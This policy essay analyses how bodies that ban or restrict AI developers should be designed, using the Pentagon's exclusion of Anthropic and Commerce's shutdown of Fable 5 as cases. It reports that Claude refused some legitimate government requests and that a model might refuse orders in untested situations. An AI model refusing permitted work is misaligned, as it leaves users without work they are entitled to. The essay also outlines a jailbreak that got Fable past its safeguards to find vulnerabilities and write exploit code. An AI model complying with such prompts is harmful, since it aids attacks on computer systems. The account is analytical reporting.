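# Who should enforce bans and restrictions on AI developers: institutions, precedents and safeguards against self-dealing and political capture

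## What a body that enforces AI bans has to do

Medicines agencies have long had the power to refuse to approve a drug, and procurement offices to bar a dishonest contractor. AI developers now face similar restrictions. A government, or an industry body under government supervision, can make a developer withdraw a model, bar it from public contracts, or forbid it to train or release a system. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten.

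An order banning or restricting an AI developer can protect the public from a dangerous system, but it can also ruin the company, hand its customers to a rival or be used to punish it for its politics. So it matters a great deal who decides to issue the order and who carries it out, even where everyone agrees on the rule.

### The measures

A restriction order limits a particular model or use by setting who may have access, where, and with what safeguards. The developer can still sell everything else. An exclusion decision bars a named developer from a market, a customer or an activity. Each measure now in use or under discussion is one or the other, and they take effect at different times.

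Withdrawal takes a model off the market after its release. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Lawfare, a legal publication, identifies this as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Penalties for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

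An enforcement body can also act before a model's release, by refusing to license it or by blocking it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two such proposals before Congress. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models inside the companies and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An idle or understaffed office keeps every model off the market if the law requires a licence, but lets every model through if the law gives it only a power to block.

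Excluding a developer from public contracts stops it from selling to the government but leaves its product on general sale. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. No US company had received that label before, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. A formal ban on public contracts, usually for a set period, is called debarment.

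A halt to training applies at the earliest stage. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) summarises the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safeguards. The milder SAFE AI Act would let federal testers hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both would be hard to enforce, because a forbidden training run may leave no trace outside the developer's own data centres.

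The most severe measure is a ban on a company or its managers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already debar people and corporations from the activities it regulates, temporarily or permanently, and it publishes their names. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, lists this among the powers an AI regulator might borrow. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further. Every AI company would need a public charter, with reapproval every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

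### Six functions and an invented case

Enforcing any of these measures involves six functions: writing the rule, opening and investigating a case, deciding it, carrying out the decision, reviewing it, and lifting it. Suppose a developer called Tarnwick releases a model, and a government laboratory then finds that the model can break into a well-defended test network without human help in four out of ten attempts.

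A regulator can't judge whether a result of four out of ten is too high until someone has set a limit. Suppose an agency had set one a year earlier, at one in ten, after publishing a draft and taking comments. Rules of this sort quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini, released that same month, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly not have been covered. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends limits on what a model can do in tests, and giving independent researchers and civil society a say in those tests, because established developers might otherwise define "security" as whatever protects their lead.

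The referring body then investigates. Tarnwick objects that the laboratory switched off safeguards that every customer's version has. The referring body must find out whether that is true, repeat the test and obtain the company's own results, by subpoena if necessary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should be free to report a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. The referring body also chooses whom to investigate. If it tests Tarnwick's model but not three similar ones, it has decided much of the outcome before anyone makes a ruling.

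The deciding body then decides whether the facts breach the rule and, if so, how to respond. Withdrawing the model may be excessive if customers use it mainly for harmless work and limiting who can use it would remove the danger. The executing body makes sure the ruling takes effect. If the model runs only on Tarnwick's servers, the company can switch it off within the hour, and the executing body then only has to check the resellers and cloud providers. A procurement ban takes longer because every contracting office has to apply it.

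Tarnwick appeals, and the reviewing body considers whether the test was sound and the measure proportionate. It may suspend the order during the appeal. In the United States, a court would also ask whether the agency had the power to act. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the AI Now Institute concludes that a law creating an AI agency should spell out the agency's powers.

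Finally, Tarnwick retrains the model and asks for it to be readmitted. If the original order named a test and a required score, the exclusion ends once the company meets those conditions, an arrangement called conditional release. Otherwise, it ends only if someone is willing to end it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the Commerce Secretary restoring certain partners' access to an Anthropic model based on his own finding that safeguards were adequate.

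If one official held all six functions, she could set the limit after seeing Tarnwick's score and leave its rivals untested. Once she had announced a danger, she would have reason to resist evidence that the laboratory made a mistake, and she would also decide the appeal. In exchange for lifting the order, she could demand cheaper software for her ministry or the departure of an executive who criticised it. She could also choose never to open the case, and nobody else could open it. Even if she were honest, outsiders could not tell. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted that some observers connected the order with the Pentagon's earlier designation.

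There are still reasons to combine some of these functions. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) observes that an agency with both technical experts and regulatory powers could write sounder rules, although testers without such powers find it easier to work with companies. That is a fair argument for keeping rule-writing and investigation close together, since both need the same scarce engineers. It doesn't extend to review, because a body can hardly give an independent hearing to appeals against its own decisions.

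### Self-dealing and capture

Self-dealing means using a place in the enforcement process for one's own gain, for example to shut out a rival or protect an investment. Industry capture means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public; *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition. Political capture means that officeholders use the regulator to punish opponents or spare allies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls this the inverse of capture and complains that proposals for AI regulation rarely confront it. He warns that a powerful regulator could retaliate against laboratories that lose political favour, or press them to cooperate with intelligence services.

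None of the three leads only to bans or only to leniency, as Tarnwick's case shows.

| | Wrongful ban | Failure to ban |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | An assessor who owns shares in a rival overstates the test result | An investigator who hopes for a job at Tarnwick closes the case |
| Industry capture | Larger developers talk the agency into a test that only Tarnwick's design fails | The agency takes Tarnwick's word that a new filter works |
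| Political capture | A minister orders withdrawal because Tarnwick's chief executive funds the opposition | A minister shelves the case because the chief executive funds the governing party |

It is debatable which of these is most likely. Most of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, though those interviews predate the US orders of 2026. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It sees more danger from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies, universities and healthcare providers, any of which might sway a central regulator. This evidence suggests that the top-left and middle-left cells of the table are less worrying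 than the bottom-left one, but a ban that serves a profession threatened by AI would not fit neatly into any of the three. Such a ban does fall under the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's wider definition of capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which includes any special interest that affects any form of state intervention.

An assessor with a financial conflict of interest can take the familiar steps of disclosing his shares and recusing himself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats political and ideological conflicts as much harder to identify and contain, since there is no shareholding to declare.

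### Independence on paper and in practice

A law can shield officials from pressure in several ways, such as removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) measures formal independence by, among other things, how long agency heads serve, who appoints them, whether the government can dismiss or reappoint them, who can overturn the agency's decisions, and where its budget comes from. It assesses independence in practice by how often staff move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency meets with politicians or industry, and whether nominations follow party lines.

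A single score cannot settle how independent an agency is, because the same source of funding can count for or against it. Fees from regulated firms free an agency from the politicians who control the treasury, and Gilardi and Maggetti's index counts them as a source of independence. The AI Now Institute regards them as a weakness, citing an estimate that fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work and describing how the agency reports back to companies on whether it met its deadlines.

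A regulator can be much more or less independent in practice than it is in law. Across 16 European regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti report only a weak and statistically insignificant link between formal independence and independence from politicians in practice. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than in law, while Sweden's was less. Sixteen cases are too few to show that legal protections have no effect, and strong protections did tend to accompany independence in practice in countries where several political actors could block change. Older agencies also tended to be more independent, an advantage a new AI regulator would not have.

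### What is particular to AI

With so few developers, a general rule can amount to a decision about one company. When an agency adopts its limit of one in ten, Tarnwick's model may be the only one that exceeds it, and everyone involved will know that, including the competitors who stand to gain. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

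The government would first need to find those testers, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a release check constrains developers only as far as the agency's staff and tools can keep up. Even a well-staffed agency would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also sell AI products that need oversight, which the AI Now Institute regards as a conflict of interest unique to this sector.

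The body also has to act quickly. Mehta puts AI's capability cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with years for the credit cycles that bank supervisors watch. When a model already on sale can break into networks, the body has to decide within days. The SAFE AI Act reflects this urgency. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. An emergency order comes before a full hearing, so it matters a great deal how soon the hearing follows and whether the order lapses without one.

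Some of the evidence will be secret, often for good reason. A complete record of how Tarnwick's model broke into the network would help others do the same. But the rule itself can also be secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models fall under a voluntary pre-release review, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The government reportedly completed the framework for that review in August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company cannot easily contest a limit it has never seen, and a reviewing body without security clearance could not easily assess that limit either.

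A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. If Tarnwick had published its weights, the model would stay in use around the world even if the company fully obeyed a withdrawal order. An appeal can end a wrongful ban, though the developer may have lost business by then, but no later ruling can take back published weights. This is a serious argument for acting early on incomplete evidence, but an official with a grudge would also use it to justify a ban.

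### Questions for each case

The same questions apply whether the excluded party is an AI developer, a construction firm or a sports federation:

- Who refers? Can a rival or a politician start a case, and who gathers the evidence?
- Who decides, and who wrote the rule that the decision applies?
- Who executes the decision, and can that body refuse or delay?
- Who reviews it? Can the reviewing body see secret evidence and suspend the order?
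- Who appoints and pays the people in these posts, and who can dismiss them?
- How does the exclusion end: on a date, on proof of stated conditions, or when the deciding body chooses?

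## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from defence contracts

Anthropic's exclusion began as a disagreement over one contract term. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed, and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it.

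### From a contract term to a ban

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, saw the restrictions as a private company's attempt to gain a veto over military operations. In January 2026 he ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

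Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

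President Trump posted his order to federal agencies on social media the next afternoon, giving heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic and forbade every military contractor, supplier or partner to do any business with the company. He said the decision was final. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day.

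Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, finished the risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March. He wrote in the four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that it had become hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

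Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the others. It reasoned that a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company weighed less than judicial interference with military supply during a war, according to MeriTalk. The department reaffirmed the exclusion in June. That month the D.C. Circuit combined Anthropic's second petition with its first, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

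### The two statutes

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2011 and protects national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Under the department's regulations, the Under Secretary for Intelligence assesses the risk, then senior officials make a joint recommendation. The Secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. The statute does not require him to hear from the company first. Lin supposed that Congress was thinking mainly of foreign enemies, who generally have no right to due process in the United States.

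The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any federal agency can use it. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or control how it works. The agency head must notify the supplier and let it respond before determining in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

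An urgency exception lets the agency head exclude the supplier first and give notice as soon as practicable afterwards, if he decides that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The supplier keeps its right to reply, and the duty to consider milder measures still applies, but the supplier must reply to an official who has already excluded it. Hegseth invoked the exception on 3 March.

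Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges to an exclusion under the newer statute must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, and no other court may hear them. The company challenged everything else in California, including the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with it.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that insisting openly on contract terms was not the covert sabotage that section 3252 describes. Anthropic also rebutted the main concern in Michael's memorandum by showing that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides for itself whether to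 install it.

She also found procedural faults. Hegseth discussed no alternatives to exclusion in his determination or his letters to Congress. Michael provided the risk assessment, which should have come from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. He said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI, but he did not show that anyone had amended the regulation.

Lin based the finding of unlawful retaliation on timing and on the officials' own words. The usage restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. Michael then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The government argued that it would have done the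 same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the department's lawyers had also said that Anthropic could have secretly altered its model whatever the contract allowed, which would mean that signing on 27 February would not have removed the danger.

She concluded that officials had breached the First Amendment by setting out to make an example of a critic, and the Fifth by giving Anthropic no chance to answer beforehand. The second finding is persuasive even to readers who doubt the first, because Michael's central mistake was technical and a single letter from Anthropic could have corrected it.

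The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the agencies from carrying out the President's order, but left the department free to stop buying Claude. She ruled against Anthropic on only one substantial point, its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

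On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary sense and reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority said the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

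The majority relied on times when Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had read similar evidence very differently. The refusals she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had also told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

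The majority's worry has some basis, because tests cannot cover every situation and a model might refuse an order in one that nobody tested. But this is true of every supplier's model, as the government accepted in California. Anthropic differed in having said which uses it objected to, and a rule that counts this against a supplier gives future suppliers a reason not to disclose their objections.

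The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure was available. According to the National Law Review, the majority thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The majority doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. Lin had given such evidence little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. On due process, the majority found that a hearing after the exclusion was enough when the government needed to act quickly. On free speech, it found that the department had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic and kept negotiating, and had acted only when the company refused the contract term.

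Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. The majority's reading makes those neighbouring words almost redundant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of a contractor's choice after the ruling: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress had meant the law for an American company that builds safety restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

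### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The definition in section 3252 requires an adversary and the one in section 4713 does not, so a company can meet the second without meeting the first. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed a wider set of measures, including the President's order and the ban on unrelated business, which made punishment a more natural explanation. But both courts were judging the conduct of the same officials over the same few days. The majority concluded from Michael's continued negotiations that the department was not hostile to Anthropic's opinions, while Lin concluded from them that it had not really feared sabotage. Neither court has to follow the other, so each finding remains in force for the measures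 that court reviewed.

In practice, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude. The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep this exclusion in place.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the panel majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings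 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Two other ways to exclude a supplier

The 2018 Act also set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Its members come from seven parts of the government, including the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce and Defense, and a White House budget official chairs it. The Council investigates a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The supplier receives the recommendation and has 30 days to respond, and the Council may tell it what changes would get the recommendation withdrawn. For defence systems, the Secretary of Defense still makes the final decision. Under this procedure, Hegseth could therefore have rejected a recommendation to exclude Anthropic, but he could not have excluded the company without one.

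Ordinary suspension and debarment follow subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, which forbid using debarment as a punishment. A designated official in the agency sends the company a notice of proposed debarment with reasons, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the two sides dispute important facts, the official holds a hearing with witnesses. The agency must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. The company can ask to have it end sooner, for example by showing that it has replaced the managers responsible.

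Under this procedure, a company usually loses access to new contracts as soon as it receives the notice, before anyone has heard its answer. The official also works for the agency that was the customer. But the official must identify a cause, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform a contract, and it is hard to see which cause would have applied to a company that had performed its contracts and declined to accept a new condition.

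| Procedure | Who investigates | Who decides | When the supplier can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | The Under Secretary for Intelligence | The Secretary | The statute requires no hearing beforehand |
| Section 4713 | The agency's own officials | The agency head | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Federal Acquisition Security Council | Officials from several agencies | The Secretary of Defense, for defence systems | After the recommendation and before the order |
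| Subpart 9.4 | The agency's own officials | A designated official in the agency | After notice and before the final debarment |

### When the customer is also the deciding body

Hegseth had the power to declare Anthropic a danger to the country, and he used it to press the company to accept a contract term when he set the deadline of 27 February. If the Pentagon had only been able to stop buying from Anthropic, the company would have lost one contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. Other suppliers could see what refusal might cost, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

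Combining the roles also affected the evidence. Michael assessed whether Anthropic was dangerous while he was trying to win the negotiation with it. By then the President and the Secretary, who could both end his career in the department, had publicly announced the answer. The regulation assigned the assessment to an official outside the negotiation, and following it would have burdened the department very little. The bodies that carried out the decision did not act as a check either. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of Claude, most within hours of the President's post.

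A California court acted quickly, granting Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued. In Washington, the court ruled more than three weeks after the 180-day period for removing Claude, counted from 5 March, had ended. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, the majority treated the department's procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the Secretary's mind. If that is the test, an official can avoid the consequences of a hearing by publicly committing to a decision before it takes place.

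The Pentagon's defenders reply that a military must be free to choose its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that their equipment will work, and unlike Anthropic's managers, they answer to an elected government for how they use it. An outside regulator would also know less than the Pentagon about what a weapons system requires.

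This is a good argument for letting the department stop buying Claude, and nobody in either case disputed its right to do so. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors. The argument also applies to some extent to subcontractors, since a department that distrusts a model will not want it inside a system that another company builds. The department could exclude the model through the terms of its contracts, although this would take longer than issuing a single order.

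The argument does not extend to the President's ban across agencies with no military role, or to Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. It also does not justify letting the customer decide whether a supplier threatens national security, which is a factual finding that affects people outside the contract. The department could have stopped using Claude immediately on its own authority and left the finding to the Council, or at least to the under secretary named in its own regulation.

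Anthropic also has no clear way to get the exclusion lifted. The section 3252 letter set no end date, and the company could appeal only to the department. Under section 4713 the agency head must review his determinations every year, so the person who excluded the company also decides whether to readmit it. He has not published conditions that Anthropic could meet to be readmitted. Accepting "all lawful uses" might satisfy him, but his lawyers' argument about secret changes to the model would still apply after the company signed.

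## The Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models

The Pentagon's exclusion left Anthropic free to sell Claude to most other customers. Three months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch off two models for every user worldwide. The public did not regain access until 1 July. The order was only a restriction, but it affected far more people than the Pentagon's ban.

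### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The US and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute.

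Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Officials then decided to cut off access and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

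The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions and said they would last until further notice, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times and based on a copy of the letter. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, writes that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

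Formally, American users could have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted Fable off the market altogether. Reddie raises the possibility that a total shutdown also suited Anthropic politically. With 90 minutes and the threat of prosecution, Anthropic had little chance to restrict access more precisely, whatever either side wanted.

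### How an export-control letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. It can change the general rules by publishing new ones, or write privately to one company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first.

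According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, often before it announces a wider public rule. Keeping those letters private makes sense, since a public notice would warn the customer. Lutnick's letter named no suspect customer and covered every foreign person, which Just Security calls unprecedented in breadth.

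It also covered foreigners inside the United States, through the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. The rule plainly fits a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the model's weights, but it much less clearly fits a foreign customer who types a question and gets an answer.

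Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a customer access to the model is probably not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave that version out of the deemed-export rule.

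The provisions that Lutnick cited were also a poor fit. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreigners and named no such use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, though he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He still doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export, noting that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

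Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. The export regulations also let a company appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior, and the order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he suspended it. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts normally use to overturn arbitrary agency action. Anthropic would have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or breached the Constitution.

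A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing some weeks earlier, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly, whatever its chances in court.

### The dispute over the danger

The government did not publish its reasons, so its account comes from unnamed officials and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

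Other officials gave different reasons. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks. There was also concern that Anthropic had shared Mythos with a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Each problem has a different remedy: a better filter for a jailbreak, a delay for weak government networks, and a shorter customer list for an unsuitable partner. Because Lutnick's letter mentioned none of these, Anthropic had to work out from meetings what would satisfy him.

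In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company then reran Amazon's tests on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of these vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic names could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company's position in an open letter.

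These results are good evidence that the demonstration was unremarkable, since anyone with access to the same models could check them. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same technique. Anthropic also chose and ran the comparison itself, but it reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's technical staff did not share the alarm that led to its order. No public account describes CAISI as having any role in the 12 June decision.

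### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order, allowing more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed blocked, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. This made some sense because the government could choose who used Mythos. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

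By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while access to Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued earlier work. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

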